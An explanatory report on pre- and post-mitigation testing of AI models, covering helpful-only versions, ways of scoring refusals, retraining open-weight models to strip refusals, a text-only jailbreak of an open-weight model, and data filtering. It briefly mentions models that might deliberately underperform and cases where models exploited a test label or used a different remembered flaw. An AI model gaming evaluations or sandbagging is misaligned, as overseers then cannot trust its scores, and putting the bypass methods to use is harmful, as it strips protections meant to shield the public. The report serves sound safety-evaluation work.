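# Testing AI models before and after safeguards: capability evaluations, adversarial testing and the reporting of results

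## What is tested before safeguards, and what after?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code and, when connected to other software, carries out tasks. The most capable models can now help with work that has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in widely used software or troubleshooting an experiment with a virus. Their developers therefore add safeguards, also called mitigations, which are meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers also test their models both without and with these safeguards. A pre-mitigation evaluation measures what a model can do when its safeguards are absent, removed or switched off, in order to estimate how much harm it could help someone cause. A post-mitigation evaluation measures what the model does with safeguards in place, in order to estimate how much of that ability a user or an attacker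 can reach.

Because of how developers make models, they rarely add safeguards at a single moment, although the words "before" and "after" suggest that they do.

### From training to release

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The network stores what it learns in its weights, a long list of numbers. At this stage the model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and problems where it earns a reward for success, until it follows instructions, reasons through hard tasks and uses tools. In deployment, the developer gives people access to the model. Most developers of leading models keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model through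 a chat product or a programming interface. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Developers add safeguards at several of these points. One is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model during post-training to decline prohibited requests or give a harmless partial answer. This is a model-level safeguard because the training changes the model's weights, so its effects come with every copy of the model. The others are system-level safeguards, which the developer builds around the model.

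Classifiers, the most active of the outer layers, are programs, often smaller AI models, that sort requests and answers into permitted and prohibited kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such arrangement in unusual detail (a system card is a developer's account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards). A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about safety, decides where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. For the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check is complete. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology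 separately from these classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to share a weakness.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, the system can either refuse a flagged request or pass it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user so. A tester who sends dangerous questions to Fable 5 may therefore be grading another model's answers. A few lines of text can also serve as a system-level safeguard. When Anthropic tested its later model Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the developer places before the conversation) improved the handling of harmful requests.

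The remaining layers concern people more than text. In account enforcement, the developer looks for patterns over time. OpenAI may respond to repeated attempts at prohibited work with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, suspension or a ban, sometimes after a human has reviewed the account. Through vetted access, security researchers or laboratories that prove their identity and purpose receive help that the public does not. The developer also protects the weights with access controls, isolated networks and teams that watch for theft by outsiders or staff. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the outer layers and train away its refusals. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore rely on very little beyond what it has trained into them, and only until someone alters them.

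### One subject in both conditions

Suppose a developer decides that its model must not help people open locks without a key. (No developer treats this as a serious danger, which makes it a convenient example; the numbers below are invented.)

For the pre-mitigation evaluation, testers give 40 questions from a locksmiths' examination to a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. It answers 34 correctly.

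For the post-mitigation evaluation, testers use the product that customers will get and act as customers would, including dishonest ones. One tester asks how to open a common door lock without the key, and the model declines. Another asks the same question but says it is research for a burglary novel. The model begins to explain, but a classifier detects lock-picking instructions in the answer and blocks it. After a dozen such attempts, the system flags the account for review. A working locksmith with a verified account asks the original question and gets a full reply.

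Neither result can stand in for the other. A burglar may not be able to get the 34 correct answers from the product, and a model that knew nothing about locks could refuse just as firmly as one that knew a lot. The testers count correct answers in the first test and prohibited help that got through in the second. A developer could also put the 40 examination questions to the refusing model, but it would get a low score mostly because it recognised the subject and refused. The score would not show whether the model would help someone who said the question was for a novel.

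### A range of configurations

In the locksmith's case, the same product answered one person and blocked another, so a simple division into "before" and "after" safeguards doesn't cover it. Testers choose among several configurations, and the four common ones are described below.

| Configuration | Trained refusals | Classifiers and monitors | What a test of it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, filters off | Absent or removed | Off | What the model can do when nothing holds it back |
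| Released model, filters off | Present | Off | How the model itself responds to a request |
| Full system, ordinary account | Present | On | What a member of the public can obtain |
| Full system, vetted account | Present | On, with some blocks lifted | What an approved professional can obtain |

The second row causes the most confusion. OpenAI runs many of its standard tests of harmful requests on the model without system-level safeguards, in order to check the model's own behaviour. Such a test comes after refusal training and before the filters, so whether to call it pre- or post-mitigation depends on which safeguard one has in mind. If a reader takes it for a test of the product, it will probably make the product look weaker than it is. If a reader takes it for a test of capability, it can make the model look less able than it is, because the trained refusals are still there. OpenAI's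 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a plain case. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological work, Astra scored 63% as it stood. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. The expert baseline was 80%, so the choice of reading decides on which side of the line the model falls. (The 90% is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong.)

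A single outside assessment may draw on several rows of the table. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested four versions of Astra before its release: a pre-release copy, a helpful-only copy and two configurations with safeguards. The pre-release copy scored 57.8% on a virology test, excluding the questions it refused. The helpful-only copy achieved 83% of the published performance on a task that involved rebuilding published biological AI models. One of the safeguarded configurations refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. Without these labels, a reader comparing the three results "for Astra" would not know that they came from different versions.

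The gap between the last two rows can be very large. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that required it to write a working demonstration that a software flaw could be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of them under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders. The difference came from changes in who was asking and what the safeguards let through, not from the model's underlying skill. Vetted access still had limits. On a separate evaluation of arbitrary cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue.

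Trained refusals can have more than one setting too. OpenAI trained Astra to have a stricter boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The model then refuses much borderline work that it would do for other accounts. A description of the model "with its safeguards" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of account.

Anthropic gives separate product names to two configurations of one new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the system card it published for both. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Mythos 5 is still a product, with certain blocks lifted, so it is not the same as the pre-mitigation model or a test version trained never to refuse.

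### Why there may be no earlier model to test

The term "pre-mitigation" is best read as describing a model's condition rather than when it was made. In some training runs, developers may come close to finishing a fully capable model before they add refusals, and testers could use a copy saved at that point. But Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may post-train a model for several goals at once, including refusal. The same training that makes the model good at laboratory problems may also teach it which ones to decline. An earlier copy would refuse less but would also be less able, so testing it would understate what the finished model can do. In that case the developer has to build a helpful-only version on purpose, and may well do so after building the model with safeguards.

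Bowen and colleagues require a pre-mitigation model to refuse no queries at all and to be at least roughly as capable as the released model on harmless subjects. OpenAI's own rules call only for a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals on the capability tests in question. This narrower standard seems enough for measuring those capabilities, provided that someone checks the refusal rate.

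A developer can also apply a safeguard earlier, by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. A helpful-only version of that model will comply with requests but still lack the knowledge. A test of this version is not strictly pre-mitigation, because the filtering remains in effect. But an attacker cannot prompt the model to recall material it was never trained on, and would have to supply the missing knowledge from elsewhere. It is reasonable to treat filtering as part of the model, and to say so when reporting the result.

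### How the vocabulary developed

OpenAI did much to popularize the paired terms. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, described a scorecard with four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously (OpenAI, 2023). Each category would receive a grade from "low" to "critical", once before mitigations and once after. If a pre-mitigation grade was "high", OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model. It would deploy a model only if the post-mitigation grade was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that grade was "high" or below.

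OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on different versions of the model. For the "before" grade, it would test base models with carefully written prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse with no mitigations in place. For the "after" grade, it would repeat the evaluations with mitigations in place, again looking for the worst case it could find.

A year later, in December 2024, the system card for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reported results from both before and after safeguards were added. Bowen and colleagues, who surveyed the leading developers soon afterwards, singled it out for comparing the two versions with specific figures and describing the methods. They found that other developers used less precise terms. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without specifying how low the refusal rate was. Meta described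 some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused requests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued in April, replaced the earlier pair of grades, one before safeguards and one after, with two reports. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, and sets out how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard renamed and the Safeguards Report as an addition, and noted that the two resembled the reports in Anthropic's safety policy.

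In the framework's change log, OpenAI calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It does not explain the flaw there, but the problem is probably that a model that refuses gets a low score, which is little guide to how much effort it would take to get round the refusal. The framework's examples of better evidence differ for each layer of safeguards. They include how often expert attackers succeed with a given amount of resources, how reliably a monitor detects misuse, and how quickly staff can fix a newly discovered vulnerability. Since that change, an "after" result in OpenAI's sense has usually been a collection of measurements in different units, so nobody can subtract it from the "before" score to find out what the safeguards achieved.

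As of late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tend to name the configuration they tested. Both use "helpful-only" for a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI also uses "railfree", and calls the copy of Astra that SecureBio used in its biology tests "bio-railfree". For tests with safeguards, OpenAI distinguishes "model-level" refusals from "system-level safeguards", and uses "safeguarded configuration" when an outside group tests the protections. "Pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" are still useful names for the two kinds of question, as long as the configuration is also stated.

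## How do testers obtain a model without its safeguards?

A released model refuses some dangerous work, so testers have to get around its refusals to measure how well it could do that work. They can test a copy saved before refusal training, train a helpful-only version, switch off the filters around the model, or reduce refusals in a single subject. They can also leave the model unchanged and count its refusals as correct answers. These methods differ widely in cost, and most can lead testers to underestimate the model's ability.

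### Altering the model or the system around it

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so obtaining one from before refusal training takes almost no extra work. Testing this copy shows what the model could do at that point. But if later training taught the model both refusals and new skills, testers can't tell from the copy's score how much of the finished model's skill it lacks.

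A helpful-only version avoids this problem when the developer starts from the finished model, or something close to it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its ability on general tests. Meta used a different method for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) states that the helpful-only version never went through alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to behave acceptably.

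Meta treats the results of this helpful-only version as an upper bound. That seems right for the model's willingness, because it attempts whatever the tester asks. But the results may understate its ability, because nobody has trained it to excel at dangerous tasks or tried every useful tool with it. OpenAI describes its own capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might raise them.

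Developers often base a model's official risk category on results without safeguards. Meta (2026) explains in its report on Muse Spark 1.1 that "high risk" refers to the model before mitigations, and puts the remaining risk of the released product at "moderate or lower".

A helpful-only version takes extra training, and the developer has to guard it because it would not refuse anyone who obtained it. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building such versions outside the usual training process can add to a company's security risks, and they recommend strict limits on access. Meta ran its most sensitive chemistry and biology tests on an isolated group of computers. It gave the model no external tools for these tests, which may have lowered the scores. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser.

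Switching off external filters takes a developer much less work, but the trained refusals stay in place. How much these refusals affect the results depends on the subject. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in cybersecurity tests, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version. The released gpt-oss had no external filters, but it scored zero on one set of questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer.

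Outsiders cannot switch off another company's filters. Meta had to access rival models through commercial cloud services, and it left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its chemistry and biology comparisons because the model refused too often.

A developer can also reduce refusals in only one subject, as OpenAI did with the "bio-railfree" copy of Astra. Such a copy is probably less dangerous to keep than one that refuses nothing, but real tasks can involve more than one subject. Rebuilding a published biological AI model, for instance, is partly a software job, so a model that still refuses cybersecurity requests might stop halfway through a task that testers had classified as biology.

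Testers can combine these methods. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI turned off the biological filters and supplied a railfree version as well as two pre-release copies. The railfree version scored 85% on the task of rebuilding biological AI models, against 82% for the earlier GPT-5.5. For four tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI's summary gives only the best score from any configuration, such as 53.5% on a virology test, so readers cannot work out how much the trained refusals lowered the pre-release copies' scores.

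### Scoring the refusals

Testers can avoid building a special version without safeguards if they decide how to score refusals. OpenAI does this on its tacit-knowledge test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological work that was also given to Astra. Each question has four possible answers. The 80% threshold is the score a group of experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer.

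As with Astra, OpenAI calculated two scores for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a predecessor of GPT-5.6. The model scored 65% with no adjustment and 83.8% when every withheld answer (a refusal or a deliberately incomplete reply) was counted as correct.

The difference of 18.8 percentage points amounts to about 11 questions. The model got 39 of the 60 right and needed 48 to reach the threshold, so it would have passed only if it could have correctly answered at least nine of the roughly 11 questions for which it withheld answers. The table adds two other ways of treating those questions. The 65% and 83.8% are OpenAI's figures, and the other two are calculated on the assumption that no withheld answer had already earned credit.

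| Treatment of the withheld answers | What it assumes | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | The model knew none of them | 65% | Below |
| Count a quarter as right | The model would have guessed | About 70% | Below |
| Leave them out | The model knew them as well as the rest | About 80% | On the line |
| Count them as right | The model knew all of them | 83.8% | Above |

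Excluding the questions a model refuses to answer could bias its score, because refusals aren't random. The refused questions are likely to be the ones closest to weapons work, and they could be harder or easier for the model than the others.

The highest figure is the sensible one to use when deciding whether to add safeguards, since overestimating the model's capability leads only to some unnecessary protection. In this case the choice made no practical difference, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as it had its predecessor.

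Comparing adjusted scores with unadjusted ones can also make models appear to have improved more than they have. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plots the unadjusted score of GPT-5.4 Thinking beside adjusted scores for newer models, and warns about this in the text. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the new models, scored 84.1%, which is about 19 points above the score shown for GPT-5.4 Thinking but only 0.3 points above that model's adjusted score.

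Counting refusals as correct doesn't help testers measure ability when a model refuses nearly everything. The released gpt-oss scored zero on written questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer them, and counting those refusals as correct would have raised its score to nearly 100%. Its true ability could have been anywhere between those scores, so OpenAI needed the retrained version to get a usable result.

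Meta drops refusals before calculating a score, which is another of the treatments in the table. On a set of multiple-choice questions about chemistry with possible weapons uses, GPT-5.4 refused 11.2% of the questions and got 81% of the rest right. Its score would have been about 72% if Meta had counted the refusals as wrong, and about 83% if it had counted them as right. Muse Spark scored 85.6%, but Meta used its helpful-only version for this test, so the comparison is between an unrestricted model and a restricted one. This is hard to notice in the report's summary table because the caption describes all the Muse Spark results as coming from the model "as-is", while a later chart attributes the same score to the helpful-only version.

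### Checking that the refusals are gone

Labelling a test "without guardrails" does not guarantee that all of a model's safeguards have been removed. In Meta's older cybersecurity tests with that label, the models still refused, and Bowen and colleagues concluded that some safeguards had probably remained. Such refusals lower a model's capability score and make it seem less dangerous.

Testers can check the effect of removing a model's safeguards by measuring its refusals and ability before and after the change. Bowen and colleagues did this in an appendix for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, which they retrained to be helpful-only. They measured refusals on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and on 39 open-ended questions about dangerous chemistry. They also gave the models a multiple-choice chemistry test, on which guessing would score about 25%.

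| Model and size in parameters | Refusals on AdvBench | Refusals on dangerous chemistry | Correct on multiple-choice chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 98% → 1% | 74% → 8% | 22% → 23% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 99% → 2% | 84% → 3% | 28% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99% → 0% | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 85% → 6% | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 69% → 5% | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% |

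The retraining removed most refusals and did little harm to chemistry knowledge, although the two smallest models had almost none to begin with, since they scored about as well as someone guessing. After retraining, Llama 3.3 (last row) refused only 5% of the general harmful requests but still refused 21% of the chemistry questions, or about eight of the 39. A tester who checked it only on AdvBench might have called it helpful-only and then underestimated its knowledge of chemistry.

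Reducing refusals also did not reliably improve accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on the open-ended questions fell from 80% to 8%, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 18% to 15%. Bowen and colleagues put limited trust in these accuracy figures because their automatic grader was inconsistent. It credited one model with more correct answers than was possible given the model's refusal rate.

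A careful tester will therefore measure refusals on the same questions as the capability test, and count evasive and partial answers as well as open refusals. The tester can then use harmless questions to check whether the retraining damaged the model. These checks would not detect a model that complies but deliberately performs badly on the test.

### Fine-tuning interfaces

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on the customers' own examples. The customer gets an altered model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers usually screen the training examples. Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past that screening, and warn that fine-tuning access can bring back abilities that refusal training had suppressed. When they surveyed the industry, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune two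 Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the training data.

A paying customer might therefore be able to make something close to a helpful-only model without stealing anything. A developer that offers fine-tuning needs to test what customers could make with it, as well as the product ordinary users see. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark assessment because it assumed that users had no access to the weights. That assumption was reasonable for a model available only inside Meta's own assistant, but it would not be if Meta sold a fine-tuning service. Meta has promised further reports if it deploys the model in substantially different settings.

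### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, anyone with the skill and computing power can do the retraining, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Defenders also use open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. For example, the model repository Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on closed models blocked its work.

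Developers of open-weight models had often reported how readily the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker would not use that version, so for gpt-oss they tried to find out what an attacker could turn the model into. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to gather specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but could not build a comparable one from scratch. OpenAI then retrained the model as such an attacker might, using the software it uses to train its own reasoning models.

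The team made one version that complied with requests, and others that they trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialist data and in using a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking-contest problems. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

In biology, the retrained model passed the rough expert baseline of 20% on the written weapons questions, where the released model had scored zero. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. OpenAI also compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge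 and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, the two models performed about equally well on average.

The cybersecurity training did little to improve the model's performance. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several connected steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts while searching public code in private, but they would be hard to hide on a live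 system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after the retraining. OpenAI also found that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models looks fairly sound. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them, and any lead gpt-oss had was likely smaller than it appeared. The upper limit of gpt-oss's ability is less certain, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and a real attacker could try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues also point out that if each release is judged against what is already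 available, a series of small improvements could take open-weight models past the High threshold without any single release looking like a large step.

The favourable result was for a model from 2025. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has since reported that its open-weight Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News. OpenAI treats Sol as having High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. One software test can't show that Kimi K3 is also at that level, but the developer of a model that strong has no reason to assume it would stay below the High threshold after worst-case retraining.

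#### Filtering the training data

A developer of open-weight models might remove some material from the training data so that an attacker has less to recover. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related text in the training data for gpt-oss. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect.

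O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered far more strictly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without any document containing several terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The models trained on the remainder knew much less about the targeted subjects than those trained on ordinary text, but were not measurably worse in others.

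The team then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, in up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier protections, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text also did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material.

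This is good evidence that the effects of filtering can survive retraining, but only against an attacker with modest resources. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, a far smaller effort than the million-dollar one OpenAI had assumed. O'Brien and colleagues also tested factual knowledge in small models, which may not predict how well a much larger model could infer the missing information by reasoning.

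Filtering has another limit, which matters for how testers should examine such a model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, because they could use information that they had never learned. Circuit breaking did hold up against this, but no defence or combination of defences that the team tried withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. Testing a filtered model from memory alone would therefore miss part of the risk. A worst-case test should include relevant documents or a search tool as well as retraining. (O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the documents could also read them directly, which limits how much the model contributes.)

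#### Tests from 2026

Recent tests show that an open-weight model's refusals may offer little protection after release. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Open-weight models in their original form refused about as consistently as closed ones, but versions modified to remove refusals failed every time. The score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 97 to about 3 out of 100, a drop similar to the one in the same model's refusals in the test by Bowen and colleagues. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

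For some models, testers can bypass the safeguards without any retraining. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% under a text-only attack.

Both tests measured whether a model would provide what someone asked for. Tech Against Terrorism states that its score does not indicate whether a person could act on the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may comply with every request and still give poor advice. To estimate how dangerous a model is without its safeguards, testers would also have to test its capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

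Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test, before an open release, how well a model resists having its refusals removed. Such a test would be useful, but results so far suggest that most models would fail it. It is more important to know what the model can do once its refusals are gone. Developers of open-weight models need to find this out before they publish the weights, because they can't add a filter or withdraw access afterwards, as they could with a closed model.

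## How is a model's capacity for harm measured?

In the locksmith example, the developer can learn little about burglary from a score of 34 out of 40 alone. They would also need to know whether ignorance of locks holds burglars back, how working locksmiths do on the same questions, and what score should cause concern. Real dangers pose the same problem. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and watch how much the model helps, so they measure something safer and infer the harm from the result.

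### From a threat to a threshold

Measuring a model's capacity for harm starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how. OpenAI's 2025 framework focuses on harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that people could not already cause with older tools. It defines two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices (people with basic training in a relevant field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment. Fixing the comparison at 2021 keeps a new model from looking harmless merely because last year's model gave similar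 help.

Specialists then look for the bottleneck, the step that would stop most would-be attackers. OpenAI hypothesises that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (what practitioners know but rarely write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment went wrong. It considers the design of new pathogens an important bottleneck for experts. Testers choose a proxy task that requires the same skill without producing anything dangerous, and usually give it to human experts to obtain a baseline. The developer then sets an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached the capability threshold.

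When a model passes that score, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the result against other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can ask for slower and more expensive studies before it makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

An error at any step carries through to the conclusion. If novices actually fail because they cannot obtain materials, a model could beat every expert at troubleshooting and still make an attack only slightly more likely.

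*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this approach a bottleneck assessment and describes two alternatives. A relative assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. It takes little work and is often sufficient for a model well behind the most capable ones. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the feared scenario, with and without the model. This takes much longer but doesn't depend on a guess about which step is the bottleneck.

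### The biology tests for GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, gives enough detail to follow OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI used four tests for the High threshold. In the virology test, each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects exactly the true ones. In two other tests, the model must identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. One uses published procedures with serious errors added, and the other uses procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work, so that the answers are not online. The fourth is the 60-question test of tacit knowledge.

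| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Published procedures | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, counting refusals as correct) |
| Unpublished procedures | 156 | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

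The models passed three of the four, and OpenAI treated the whole family as High. It described this as a precaution that later laboratory studies might overturn.

Except for the tacit knowledge test, each threshold is the experts' 80th percentile, the score that about four in five of them did not beat. With 12 experts, that falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, and with 19, between the fourth- and fifth-best, so one unusually good or careless participant could shift the threshold noticeably. The model's score is also uncertain. Sol's 43.5% on the published procedures means about 47 right answers out of 108. If those questions are a fair sample of such problems, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 53%. Sol probably did fall short of the experts' 54%, but the margin is too small to rely on heavily.

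The choice of the 80th percentile does not follow from the threat model. A novice might gain a lot from advice as good as an average expert's, which would be a reason to set the line lower. Or the novice might need every step to be right, and could then still fail with help from a model that is correct 55% of the time. The choice makes little difference for the virology test, since Sol scored far above both the experts' average and the line. It could matter for the published procedures, where the one failure might have been a pass at a lower percentile.

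Two of the tests may also be saturated, meaning that they no longer separate good models from better ones. On both the tacit-knowledge test and the unpublished procedures, the best GPT-5.6 model scored below the earlier GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thinks saturation and noise could explain this. Saturation is plausible at a score of 84% but more puzzling at 48%, where the model still misses about half the questions. Perhaps those questions are ambiguous, or the grader expects details that no reader could infer. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed the old threshold, but not by how much.

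#### The tests for Critical

OpenAI used three tests of biological design for its Critical threshold in biology, and no GPT-5.6 model passed any of them. Each test has weaknesses that affect what can be concluded from a failure.

In one test, the model studies 5,000 variants of the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and then predicts how well another 1,000 will assemble. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model put the variants in the right order and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the right one. Sol scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, and a freely available protein model scored 0.288. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.528, and OpenAI later reported 0.528 for GPT-6 Astra too. The three successive models may have scored so similarly because this skill has stopped improving, or because noise in the laboratory data limits how high any model can score.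 If that limit is below 0.600, no model could reach the threshold, and a score below it would not be reassuring.

Another test presents five similar proteins and asks which of them bind to a target. Only one does, but the model is not told this. The threshold was 30%, and Sol scored 7.6%. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that some unfinished versions had inferred the number of binders from a label in the test's software containing "single_true". With that hint, a model could score about 20%, two-thirds of the threshold, by guessing.

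In the last test, the model designs DNA sequences that bind strongly to proteins that control genes. To pass, it had to beat a free design program in 90% of 550 tasks. Sol did so in 13.7%. Another computer model rated the designs, so a higher score could have come from imitating that model's mistakes. OpenAI has since retired the binding and DNA tests.

### What a pass or a failure can show

Testers can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that misses the fault in a procedure might still find it under better conditions, so capability scores are lower bounds on what a model can do.

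Testers need to see a model succeed at a task close to the feared harm before concluding that it has a dangerous capability. Before ruling the capability out, they need to see it fail at a task easier than the harm, despite a serious attempt to get its best performance. One of the tests that OpenAI introduced with Astra uses an easier task in this way. The model receives laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutations in a well-studied human protein and predicts the measurements for the rest. Predicting them is a much more constrained task than designing something new, so OpenAI treats a poor score as a sign that the model also lacks the harder skill. Developers can also rule out a capability by comparing models. Sol did not reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI applied that finding to the two smaller GPT-5.6 models because they did worse on related tests.

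The lower bound applies only to the task that was set. Sol's 55.5% is a lower bound on its ability to answer virology questions, and does not establish how many novices it would help to succeed. A score can also overstate a model's ability at the task itself. Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. In one case, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI suspects that earlier exposure to published flaws inflated the result, and built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Cheating on a test can also inflate a score.

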